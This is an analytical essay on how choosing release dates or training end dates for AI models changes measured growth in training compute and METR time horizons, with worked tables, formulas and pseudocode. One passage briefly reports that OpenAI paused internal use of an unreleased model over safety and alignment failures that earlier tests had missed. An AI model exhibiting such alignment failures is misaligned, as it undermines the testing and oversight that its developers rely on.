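By comparison, the method of counting operations matters little. The usual formula gives 6 × 280 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Rae and colleagues' figure is a quarter higher, partly because it includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. If compute grows 5x per year, that difference equals less than two months of growth.

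The delay also changes the order of the models. Rae and colleagues describe Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model published in 2021, as a predecessor in the literature. Jurassic-1 was published first, but Gopher had finished training before it appeared.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated by a remark

Amodei's essay also contains the best public evidence of when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that the training "was conducted 9-12 months ago". Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, dates the essay to 29 January 2025, which puts the training between late January and late April 2024.

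Amodei may have meant that the run lasted the whole three months, a typical length for a large model at the time, and ended in late April. Or the remark may have been a rough date for a shorter run, which could have ended at any point in that period.

It is also unclear which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Amodei meant in his remark about training. Anthropic released the first in June 2024 and an updated one with the same name in October. The June version is more likely, because elsewhere in the essay Amodei writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which points to June. Anthropic also probably trained the October version further after April. The lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the June version, and six to nine months if he meant the October one. Someone who picked the wrong version could date the release four months late.

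Amodei gives a date for a competitor's model too. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in November and December 2024 and released it about a month before the essay. The two models came out about six months apart, but Amodei puts the difference in age at seven to ten months. The correction for different lags gives the same result. With a lag of two to five months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about one month for DeepSeek-V3,

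gap in training end dates = 6 + (2 to 5) − 1 = 7 to 10 months.

Using release dates would therefore understate Anthropic's lead by one to four months. Amodei had an interest in showing a long lead, since he was arguing that DeepSeek's success does not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they are plausible. Training must have ended before the June release, and even a five-month lag is shorter than GPT-4's.

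### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 on four sets of dates

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, late May 2020) with GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, March 2023) also gives a growth rate directly. Compute grew by a factor of 67 in 2.79 years, so

growth rate = 67^(1 / 2.79) ≈ 4.5x per year.

If an analyst changes GPT-4's date to August 2022, when it finished training, but keeps GPT-3's release date, the interval shrinks to about 2.2 years and the growth rate rises to 6.7x per year. The new date is more accurate as a training date, but the growth rate is now measured from the release of GPT-3 to the end of GPT-4's training.

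Suppose GPT-3 also had a seven-month lag, so its training ended in late October 2019. The table shows the result for each combination of dates.

| Date used for GPT-3 | Date used for GPT-4 | Years between | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, May 2020 | Release, March 2023 | 2.8 | 4.5x |
| Release, May 2020 | Training end, August 2022 | 2.2 | 6.7x |
| Assumed training end, October 2019 | Release, March 2023 | 3.4 | 3.5x |
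| Assumed training end, October 2019 | Training end, August 2022 | 2.8 | 4.5x |

Applying either convention to both models gives a rate of 4.5x. Mixing the conventions gives 3.5x or 6.7x, depending on which model gets the earlier kind of date. With consistent dates, the rate would reach 6.7x only if GPT-4 had used three times as much compute as Epoch estimates.

The perfect agreement between the first and last rows depends on the assumption that the two lags were equal. GPT-3's real lag may have been shorter. In general,

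growth rate = 67^(1 / (2.79 + GPT-3's lag − GPT-4's lag)),

with the lags in years. Keeping GPT-4 at August 2022 gives the following results:

| GPT-3's lag | Growth per year by training end date |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7x |
| 2 months | 5.8x |
| 4 months | 5.2x |
| 7 months | 4.5x |
| 10 months | 4.0x |

The two-month row is a realistic case, because Cottier and colleagues assume 60 days between training and publication when they have no better date. An analyst who used their rule for GPT-3 and OpenAI's statement for GPT-4 would get a growth rate of 5.8x. That rate is correct by training end date if the gap for GPT-3 was two months, and the release dates then understate growth. If the gap was seven months, 5.8x is an error caused by combining a default with a disclosed date. The calculation can't show which gap is right, so the growth rate by training end date is best reported as a range.

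Mixing dating conventions can also create a break in the trend. Epoch's comparison includes a third model, Google's Gemini Ultra, which took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and came out in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4. By release date, growth was 4.5x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.4x per year from GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra. Moving only GPT-4 to August 2022 changes these rates to 6.7x and 2.0x, so growth appears to slow sharply after GPT-4.

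Shifting GPT-4's date changes the slope of a single line through all three models only from 4.3x to 4.4x, because GPT-4 is in the middle. The choice of date matters more when comparing one part of the chart with another, or when it shifts the first or last model.

Mixing types of date also affects projections. If compute had grown 4x to 5x per year from GPT-3's release, the largest model in August 2022 would have taken between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would then have used two to three times the predicted compute. When both models are dated by release, GPT-4 falls between the 4x and 5x predictions, as Epoch found.

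When an analyst has a training date for only one of two models, calculating the growth rate from both release dates is safer than mixing a training date with a release date. The analyst can mention the training date separately.

### The dispute over o3

Capability trends have the same problem. By spring 2025, METR had found that the length of task models can complete, which it calls the time horizon, was doubling about every seven months. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then appeared to be above the trend, and a dispute began over how to date the model.

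OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. Willison (2024), who covered the event live, took its title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", as a sign that people would not be able to try the model yet. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and METR published its measurement of about 1.5 hours the same day.

In early May, Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, asked what the trend would have looked like if METR had tested o3 when OpenAI announced it. The previous model, o1, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, and Ruthenis dated it to its announcement on 12 September 2024. That made a 2.25-fold increase in 98 days. There are about 2.14 such periods in seven months, so

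growth per seven months = 2.25^2.14 ≈ 5.67x,

compared with 2x on METR's trend. At that rate, the best public model should have had a time horizon of about 4.6 hours by the time Ruthenis wrote, and there was no sign of one. Progress would have looked far behind schedule, although the models were exactly the same. Ruthenis concluded that the apparent speed of progress depended on OpenAI's arbitrary decision about when METR could test a model.

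One of the researchers behind METR's trend replied that METR uses the dates when models become public, not the dates when it tests them. The same researcher thought extrapolating from two points was not very meaningful, because chance differences in scores and release schedules average out only over more models. Another commenter accepted that lags vary and that the trend would not reliably predict a result to within six months, but thought this acceptable because the trend is based on many releases. A third said that the model OpenAI showed in December seemed completely different from the one METR tested. Someone also asked whether Ruthenis objected to Moore's law, which describes the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip and also relies on release dates. Ruthenis replied that Moore's law was more reliable, perhaps because the chip industry had made it a target.

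Ruthenis was right that the dates determine the result when there are only two models. There are more dates to choose from than the posts suggest, because OpenAI released only o1-preview, an early version, in September and the full o1 on 5 December. The next table keeps the 2.25-fold increase and changes only the dates.

| Date used for o1 | Date used for o3 | Days between | Growth per seven months |
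|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 12 September | Announcement, 20 December | 99 | 5.6x |
| Release, 5 December | Release, 16 April | 132 | 3.6x |
| Announcement, 12 September | Release, 16 April | 216 | 2.2x |
| Release, 5 December | Announcement, 20 December | 15 | Over 80,000x |

The first row differs slightly from Ruthenis's 5.67x because Ruthenis dated the o3 announcement a day earlier. In the last two rows, one result matches METR's trend almost perfectly and the other is absurd, but neither is meaningful because both rows mix dating conventions, as the corrected GPT-4 date did.

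A growth rate calculated from the same two models can vary widely even when both are dated by release. Ruthenis also compared o3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 51 days earlier. Treating the gap as two months and the increase in time horizon as 1.5-fold gave growth of 4.1x per seven months. Using the exact 51 days gives 5.3x. According to a comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 54 minutes on an updated set of tasks, which makes the increase 1.7-fold and the growth 8.2x.

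The scores are uncertain too. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the limited choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions. The increase from o1 to o3 was only slightly larger than that. All models attempt the same tasks, so they share part of this error. The ratio between two models is therefore more certain than either score, but it is still a weak basis for a growth rate.

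A trend fitted to many models depends much less on the date of any one. Suppose a new model comes out every seven months with twice the time horizon of the one before. An analyst then moves the newest model's date four months earlier, roughly the gap between o3's announcement and its release.

| Models in the fit | Period covered | Doubling time before the shift | Doubling time after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
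| 2 | 7 months | 7.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 4 | 21 months | 7.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 11 | 70 months | 7.0 months | 6.8 months |

METR's trend at the time ran from 2019, when GPT-2 was released, to 2025, so the last row is the closest match. The reply about averaging is therefore correct for the long trend, but it is less reassuring about claims that progress has recently sped up, which often depend on a handful of models. Ruthenis raised a related objection, that it was suspicious for the first new model to be off the line when all the earlier ones had been very close to it. Ruthenis later partly withdrew the criticism after finding that o3 was roughly on trend if GPT-2 and GPT-3 were left out, which gave a doubling time of about 130 days.

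The strongest objection is that there were two different o3 models, because it challenges the thought experiment itself. METR measured only the version that OpenAI released in April, but Ruthenis combined that score with the date of the December version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on abstract puzzles, had tested the December version. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the foundation as saying that the public o3 "is a different model" and that every released setting used less computing power than the version it had tested. In the same article, an OpenAI employee says the company optimized the released version for speed and everyday use.

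The foundation also had trouble repeating its December test. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, quotes Mike Knoop of the ARC team as reporting that fewer than half of the tasks returned any result at the released model's highest setting, even after the team had spent more than $50,000. The time-outs show that a score from one version can't simply be assigned to the other's date, though they aren't evidence that the released model was less capable. The December version might have scored above or below 1.5 hours on METR's tasks.

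Later models provide a partial test. *tdko's Shortform* reports that METR measured 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The table compares GPT-5's result with projections from o3.

| Starting date for o3 | Assumed growth | Projected time horizon on 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release, 16 April | Doubling every 7 months | 2 h 13 min |
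| Release, 16 April | Doubling every 130 days | 2 h 48 min |
| Announcement, 20 December | Doubling every 7 months | 3 h 14 min |
| Announcement, 20 December | 5.67x per seven months | About 10 hours |

The measured value is closest to METR's original trend with o3 dated by release. One model isn't enough to establish how fast progress was, especially with scores this uncertain, but the ten-hour figure was clearly wrong. This supports Ruthenis's point that the calculation from two announcements would have misled people, and the METR researcher's point that extrapolating from two models means little.

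The exact date of o3 also can't explain why METR's trend sped up. In a discussion titled *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a commenter estimated when the change began by fitting two lines with a break between them. The median estimate was April 2024, and 95% of the estimates fell before mid-May 2024, when OpenAI had not announced o1-preview. Moving o3 by four months could change the slope of the second line but would probably not produce a break several months earlier.

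The choice of date matters more when an analyst compares calendar years, because o3 was announced in 2024 and released in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explicitly uses public release dates, so o3 counts as a 2025 model. By that rule, the best time horizon rose 3.4x, from o1's 40 minutes at the end of 2024 to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. If o3 counted towards 2024 instead, with its April score, the increase in 2025 would be only 1.5x. Redwood Research was already lowering its expectations because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast, and dating o3 by its announcement would have made the year look much slower.

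## Models released late or never, and filters that depend on the date

Whether o3 is dated by its announcement or its release changes its position on the chart. Undisclosed models don't appear on the chart at all. Dates also affect which known models an analyst counts, because many trends include only models that were large for their time.

### Why the last months look slow

Suppose developers finish two models on the same day every half year, a small one and a flagship with four times its compute. Compute for both grows 5x per year. Developers release the small model three months later and the flagship, which needs more testing, nine months later. The table gives compute relative to the first small model, with release dates in brackets.

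| Training ends | Small model | Flagship | Largest model known on 31 Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | 1 (Apr 2025) | 4 (Oct 2025) | 4 |
| Jul 2025 | 2.2 (Oct 2025) | 9 (Apr 2026) | 9 |
| Jan 2026 | 5 (Apr 2026) | 20 (Oct 2026) | 20 |
| Jul 2026 | 11 (Oct 2026) | 45 (Apr 2027) | 11 |

On 31 December 2026, an analyst who plots the seven released models by training end date gets a growth rate of 3.6x per year. The largest model known from July is little more than half the size of the one from January. Once the last flagship comes out in April 2027, a line through all eight models gives 5x per year. By then, developers have finished another flagship that is missing from the data. There is therefore always an apparent slowdown, but only in the most recent months.

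A chart by release date would not have this gap as long as each kind of model kept its usual lag, because a model due out next April isn't yet supposed to be on it. The gap would appear there only if developers started to hold flagships back for longer. For a chart by training end date, the remedy is to stop early:

last complete date = date of the chart − longest usual lag.

In the example that is 31 March 2026, and the six models trained by then give exactly 5x.

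The number of missing models is roughly the number finished per year multiplied by the average lag in years. If developers finish ten frontier models a year and release them after six months on average, about five are missing at any time.

### Late models and models that never come out

A late model eventually gets its point, but a model that stays secret leaves a permanent gap. That doesn't necessarily distort the growth rate. If developers had always kept a model four times larger than their best public one, the chart would be too low by a factor of four and its slope would be correct. The slope changes if the practice spreads. When the ratio between the largest model and the largest public model rises by a factor of r over n years,

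measured growth rate = g / r^(1/n).

If the ratio rises from 1 to 4 over four years, true growth of 5x per year appears as 3.5x.

An unreleased model can still appear on a compute trend chart. Gopher does, because DeepMind published its training compute in a paper. Epoch AI adds a model to its database only if there is reliable documentation that it exists, and plots it only if there is a compute estimate, which depends on what companies publish. A publicly known model can therefore be missing from the chart.

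On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old idea about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a new general-purpose reasoning model, but did not give its name, its training compute or the date its training ended. The announcement provides only a latest possible date. The model existed some time before 20 May, because outside mathematicians had already checked the proof and written a companion paper.

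The model was still internal two months later. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported on 22 July that OpenAI had paused staff use of the model because of safety and alignment failures, some of which its earlier tests had missed, and had then allowed limited internal access again.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had "already helped solve long-standing open problems" in mathematics. If GPT-6 Astra was the May model or a later version of it, the May model was late by at least three and a half months, enough time for compute growing 5x per year to increase by a factor of 1.6. If it was a different model, the May model may never come out. The launch page doesn't establish which model it was, so an analyst shouldn't enter September as the May model's release date.

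Like OpenAI, Anthropic has such a model. On 30 November 2026, it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results.

Neither case proves that the models missing from the charts are the largest. An internal model can be an existing base model with better post-training, which can make it much more capable with little extra compute. An analyst who claims that secret models hide growth in compute needs evidence of their size, such as the number of chips in the developer's data centres.

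In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute of the largest models had doubled only about every 10 months since 2016, compared with every 6 months for models overall. They listed undisclosed large models as one possible cause, along with the chip shortage, limited budgets and the difficulty of running very large clusters.

If the slowdown had come only from models that were released late, it should have disappeared as they came out. But in May 2024, with about three times as many compute estimates, Epoch AI still found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, to 4.2x per year. Late releases are therefore an unlikely explanation. This doesn't rule out an effect from models that were never released, but the other causes could explain the slowdown without them.

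### Reviews, approvals and competition

Several changes in 2026 could lengthen delays for the largest models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

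Other steps come after training. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models had to pass before staff could use them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

The effect on a chart depends on when the delay happens:

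| What is delayed | Training end date | Release lag | Is the slowdown on a chart by release date real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the whole run | Later | Unchanged | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, after pretraining has ended | Later for post-training, unchanged for pretraining | Longer from the end of pretraining | Only partly, as most of the compute may already be spent |
| Staff use or release, after all training | Unchanged | Longer | No |

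A review lengthens the lag between the end of training and release only if it finishes last. If engineers need two months to prepare a product and reviewers take six weeks over the same period, the review doesn't change the release date. Outsiders can seldom tell whether product work or review delayed a model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that extra evaluations had placed the model in the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. The release began within days, so any delay came before the post, which doesn't give the training end date needed to measure it.

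Government approval could delay releases further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of them law as of 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If approval took 90 days, compute growing 5x per year would increase by a factor of 1.5 in that time. A rule that covered only the most advanced models would delay the releases at the top of the chart and leave the other dates unchanged, as in the invented table.

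Competition, by contrast, pushes developers to release sooner, because a finished model earns nothing from customers until it is on sale. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI also described its own pause in training and evaluation as costly for this reason. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) commented that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals' releases.

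This is evidence of pressure to release quickly, but it doesn't measure lags. Frequent releases don't imply short lags either. A developer that releases a model every two months can still hold each one for six months, with three waiting at any time.

The average lag could therefore move in either direction. It seems more likely that lags will increasingly differ between models, because the new reviews most affect the largest and most capable models, while competition affects all of them. Analysts should be especially careful with an apparent slowdown limited to the very largest models of the past year.

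### Filters that rank models by date

Most frontier trends leave out small models, and the usual test of size is relative to other models of the time. A model's rank is

rank = 1 + number of models with an earlier date and more compute.

A model dated later is ranked against more predecessors. In a field where compute grows 5x per year, a year's delay can lower a model's rank considerably even though its compute hasn't changed.

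Epoch AI uses a rule of this kind to flag frontier models, but its pages give different cutoffs. The list of fields defines frontier models as the top 5 by training compute as of their release date, while the overview in *Data on AI Models* (2025) and the current database page give the top 10. A copy of the database page archived in January 2025 gives the top 5. The changelog for 2 May 2025 records only that Epoch clarified the criterion. Epoch probably changed the rule from 5 to 10 and left the old number in the list of fields. Users can check the file they download by counting, for each flagged model, the earlier models with more compute. If the count is five or more for any flagged model, the flag can't mean the top 5.

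The choice of cutoff hardly affects the long-run growth rate. Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 for models released between 2010 and May 2024, and all the results were between 5.15x and 5.44x per year. The top 5 gave 5.32x and the top 10 gave 5.27x.

One clear advantage of ranking by release date is that later releases can't change an earlier year's top 10. That top 10 changes only if Epoch corrects an old entry or adds one it had missed. Ranks by training end date are provisional, because a newly released model may have finished training before models already in the list and push some of them out. Neither method reveals that a secret model is missing, because the next-largest public model takes its place.

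To compare China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI ranks models within each group, takes the rolling top 10, and then keeps language and multimodal models released since 2018. Both the rolling top 10 and the 2018 cutoff depend on the date. A difference in release lags between the two groups can't change the ranks, because Chinese models are compared only with each other, but it can still shift one group's trend line relative to the other's.

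Sevilla and colleagues used a different filter in 2022. They compared each model with those published within 1.5 years of it (a table in the same paper has 2 years) and calculated a Z-score:

Z = (log₁₀ C − neighbours' average log₁₀ C) / neighbours' standard deviation.

Sevilla and colleagues dropped models with a Z-score below −2 as outliers. They classed models from late 2015 onwards with a Z-score of 0.76 or above as large-scale. They first picked out both groups by eye and then chose thresholds that matched.

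Changing a model's date changes the neighbours it is compared with. Suppose their average compute rises by 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Each year of delay then lowers the model's Z-score by 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A model that scores 1.0 by training end date but is released a year later scores 0.5 by release date, so it moves from the large-scale trend to the regular one. With the same delay, a small model at −1.7 would fall to −2.2 and drop out of the analysis.

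The newest models have the opposite problem, because all their neighbours are older. If models are spread evenly over time, those neighbours are on average nine months older than the model, which raises its Z-score by almost 0.4. That is about half the 0.76 threshold, so some recent models may count as large-scale only until their successors come out.

The choice of filter can affect the estimated growth rate more than the dates assigned to the models. Using the same data for 2010 to May 2024, Epoch found that training compute grew 5.3x per year for the running top 10 models and 3.7x per year for models that passed the old Z-score test.

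### How one late release changes the records

The strictest filter keeps only models trained with more compute than every model before them. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to these record-setting models because outliers tend to dominate. They had seven such models for 2016 to 2022, and the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months. With so few points, the date of a single model can change the estimated doubling time substantially.

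The next table has five invented models. Four come out three months after training ends, but the developer of the fifth, Cedar, holds it back for 13 months.

| Model | Training ends | Release | Compute (Elm = 1) | Record by training end? | Record by release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Jan 2024 | Feb 2025 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Elm | Apr 2024 | Jul 2024 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Hazel | Oct 2024 | Jan 2025 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
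| Larch | Apr 2025 | Jul 2025 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Maple | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | 11 | Yes | Yes |

By release date, Elm sets the first record. Cedar never sets one because it comes out a month after Hazel, which is slightly larger. A line through Elm, Hazel, Larch and Maple gives a growth rate of 5.0x per year. By training end date, Cedar sets the first record and Elm is too small to set any. A line through Cedar, Hazel, Larch and Maple gives 2.7x per year.

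An analyst could easily miss this by using release dates to select the records and then replacing those dates with training end dates. Elm, Hazel, Larch and Maple all have the same lag, so the growth rate would still be 5.0x and the choice of date would seem not to matter. The test is valid only if the analyst changes the dates of all five models before reselecting the records.

A broader filter fixes the selection problem, but the result still depends on the choice of date. A running top 3 includes all five models under both conventions, yet gives 5.1x by release date and 3.2x by training end date. The whole difference comes from the date assigned to Cedar.

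Whether Gopher counts as a record-setting model for training compute depends on which date is used. It set a record by training date, because it used about twice as much compute as GPT-3, the largest model known when Gopher finished training. But two months before DeepMind's paper came out, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that used more training compute, so Gopher did not set a record by publication date.

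## Testing a trend against other dates and reporting the result

Changing Gopher's date moves its point on the chart and can affect whether a filter selects it. To find out how much a growth rate depends on release dates, an analyst therefore has to repeat the analysis with other dates, starting from the full list of models.

### Refitting the models with known dates

The usual fit by release date gives the growth rate to test. The next step is to fit only the models with a known training end date, once by release date and once by training end date. Five of the models discussed earlier have both enough evidence for this and a compute figure in Epoch AI's list of notable models. Where the evidence gives only an interval for a date, the table uses the midpoint.

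| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training end | Publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 6.3 × 10²³ | 20 Dec 2020 | 8 Dec 2021 | 12 months |
| BLOOM | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6 Jul 2022 | 11 Jul 2022 | Under a week |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 Aug 2022 | 15 Mar 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 14 Mar 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 28 Nov 2024 | 24 Dec 2024 | 1 month |

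Least squares gives growth of 2.6x per year by publication date and 1.9x by training end date. Neither rate describes the frontier, because BLOOM and DeepSeek-V3 were much smaller than the largest models of their time. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only five points. An ordinary 90% interval around the 2.6x runs from 0.5x to 13x.

The difference between the two rates is still informative, because both fits use the same compute figures. The first model in the table has the longest lag and the last has one of the shortest, so the publication dates span less time than the training end dates. This makes growth look faster when models are dated by publication. Without Gopher the rates are 2.3x and 1.6x, so the difference doesn't depend on that one model.

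Developers that disclose training details may not be typical. In its breakdown of compute growth since 2018, Epoch AI got 4.17x per year from all training compute figures and 4.27x from the models that also had a known chip type, chip count and training time. Limiting the sample to those models hardly changed the growth rate, but it could still affect the measured lag between training and release, since a developer that publishes its training logs may also release its models quickly.

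### Drawing lags for the other models

For each of the other models, the analyst can draw a random lag and subtract it from the release date, then fit the line and repeat many times. Sevilla and colleagues randomly varied their compute estimates in this way, but not their dates.

Drawing lags from a distribution with a median of four months, and 90% of values between about 1.3 and 12 months, fits the few known cases reasonably well. Some delays are longer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own systems internally, mentions that OpenAI's speech model Voice Engine was available internally for over a year before its public release. The same study warns that public evidence on internal use is limited, so the analyst should state that the range is a judgement.

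A second set of draws should let the lag rise with compute, by the same number of months per tenfold increase for every model in a draw. In outline:

```
for stop in (download date, download date - 12 months):
  base = growth rate of frontier(all models, release date),
         from start to stop
  for scenario in (independent, rising with compute):
    repeat 1,000 times:
      k = 0 if independent, else random from 0 to 2 months
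      for each model:
        if evidence gives an interval for training end:
          end = random day in the interval
        else:
          lag = random lag + k * log10(compute / 10^25)
          end = release date - max(lag, 0)
      top = frontier(all models, end)
      keep models in top with end between start and stop
      save growth rate of compute against end
    report base, median, 5th and 95th percentiles
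```

The code selects the frontier again in every draw from all models with a compute estimate, so it needs data on more than the models already flagged as frontier by release date. Missing small models hardly matter. Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections, but a model of that size is too small to enter a recent top 10.

The code also applies the start and stop dates to the drawn training end dates. Keeping the same models and only subtracting random lags would flatten the line, so that a trend of exactly 5x per year by release date would become 4.8x per year when fitted over six years and 3.5x when fitted over two. If models can enter and leave the period as their dates change, independent lags should leave the rate close to 5x. The start date must therefore come well after the file's first entries, and only the run of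 the code that stops 12 months early has nearly all the models at the end of its period.

The flattening calculated earlier for random lags also applies to models chosen by training end date. It largely disappears in a chart of every model released between two dates, as long as models are released at a steady rate and the mix of lags stays the same.

If the lag between training end and release rises with compute, the choice of date changes the estimated growth rate. If compute grows 5x per year by release date, a lag that lengthens by one month per tenfold increase in compute means growth of 5.5x per year by training end date, and a lag that lengthens by two months means 6.2x. According to Epoch AI, compute on the frontier trend has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, so two months per tenfold increase would make the typical lag eight months longer now than it was in 2020. There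 is no public evidence of such a large change.

A shift in the estimated rate from 5.0x to 4.8x is no reason for concern. The analyst should worry if the conclusion changes, for example if a reported slowdown disappears in 200 of the 1,000 draws. Another bad sign is if independent lags move the median far from the release-date rate, because a few models must then be determining the slope. If only the fit that excludes the last 12 months gives a different result, the recent change may be real or may come from models that are still unreleased, so the analyst should call it provisional.

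The 5th and 95th percentiles reflect only uncertainty in the assumed lags. Resampling the models and varying their compute in the same draws gives a fuller interval. Epoch AI combined uncertainties this way to estimate when training runs will reach their maximum sensible length, randomly sampling both the trend in run length and the estimates of the limit. The spread from dates alone is worth reporting separately to show how much it contributes.

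### Dating error compared with other uncertainties

Over long periods, changes in the lag between training end and release affect estimated growth rates by less than the uncertainty that analysts already report. The table shows three of Epoch AI's growth rates by release date, and what each would be by training end date if the lag became three months shorter or longer over the period. The first two rates come from its 2024 analysis. The third is its current estimate, for which the calculation treats the period since 2020 as six years.

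| Models and period | Rate by release date | 90% interval | Lags 3 months shorter | Lags 3 months longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x | 4.0x | 4.2x |
| Notable models, February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x–11.8x | 3.8x | 5.3x |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 4x–6x | 4.7x | 5.4x |

The change in lag has the largest effect in the second row, but the interval there is so wide that correcting the dates would hardly improve the estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that most compute estimates for the largest recent runs are uncertain and informal, and that assumptions about other trends may have influenced them. If an analyst estimates a model's compute partly from the trend, that estimate can't be independent evidence for the trend.

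Growth rates measured over short periods are unreliable even without dating errors. *AI Sovereignty* compares the median training compute of notable models in successive years and gets growth of 48x from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35x from 2024 to 2025, an average of about 8x per year. Plausible lags couldn't explain such a large difference between the two years. It more likely reflects a change in the kinds of models in the sample.

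Leaving out two models can matter more than the choice of date. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted a trend to frontier compute that changed slope around 2018. Growth after the change was 3.3x per year with DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, and 4.2x without them. Epoch preferred the second figure because most of the programs' compute had gone into simulating games. Excluding them hardly changed a single line fitted from 2010 to May 2024, which grew 5.26x per year with them and 5.30x without. They had a larger effect on the later rate because they used unusually large amounts of compute and came out just before the change in slope. Switching from one type of date to another would have had the same effect only if the lag between the two had grown by about 13 months between 2018 and May 2024.

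The compute figures for these two programs have since changed even more. Epoch AI used to put both above 10²³ FLOP. Its current list of notable models gives 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Master and 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero, at least 150 times less. On a trend of 5x per year, a factor of 150 equals about three years of growth. The list also dates AlphaGo Master to October 2017, although it was already beating professionals online in January, but nine months of growth on that trend is only a factor of 3.3. By the new figures, both programs used less compute than AlphaGo Lee, an earlier version from January 2016. Repeating the 2024 exclusion today would therefore remove models that are no longer outliers.

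For a single model, the two kinds of error are easy to compare in months. Epoch AI intends its confidence grades as 90% intervals. At 5x per year, they are equivalent to the following errors in date:

| Grade of compute estimate | Margin either way | Equivalent error in date |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 8 months |
| Likely | 10x | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31x | 26 months |

For GPT-4, with a lag of seven months and a "Speculative" compute estimate, better evidence about compute would help more than a better date.

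### The effect on forecasts

A forecast extends the fitted line to a future date or compute level. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that if growth of about 5x per year continues until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. Five years of growth at 5x gives a factor of 3,125, compared with about 1,000 at 4x and almost 7,800 at 6x. A six-month difference between release and training end changes the 5x projection by a factor of 2.2. This is less than the effect of the uncertainty in the growth rate, but it is enough to reduce the projected increase by more than half.

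Forecasts of when a model will reach a given size are more sensitive to the choice of date. The largest known run on Epoch AI's site is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI released the model on 9 July 2025. The time from then until a model reaches a compute level C is

years = log(C / 5 × 10²⁶) / log g.

At growth of 5x per year, compute would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in log 20 / log 5 ≈ 1.86 years, so the release would come in May 2027. Subtracting the lag from training end to release gives the month training would end.

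| Level and growth rate | Release | Training ends, 3-month lag | Training ends, 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP at 4x | Sep 2027 | Jun 2027 | Dec 2026 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP at 5x | May 2027 | Feb 2027 | Aug 2026 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP at 6x | Mar 2027 | Dec 2026 | Jun 2026 |
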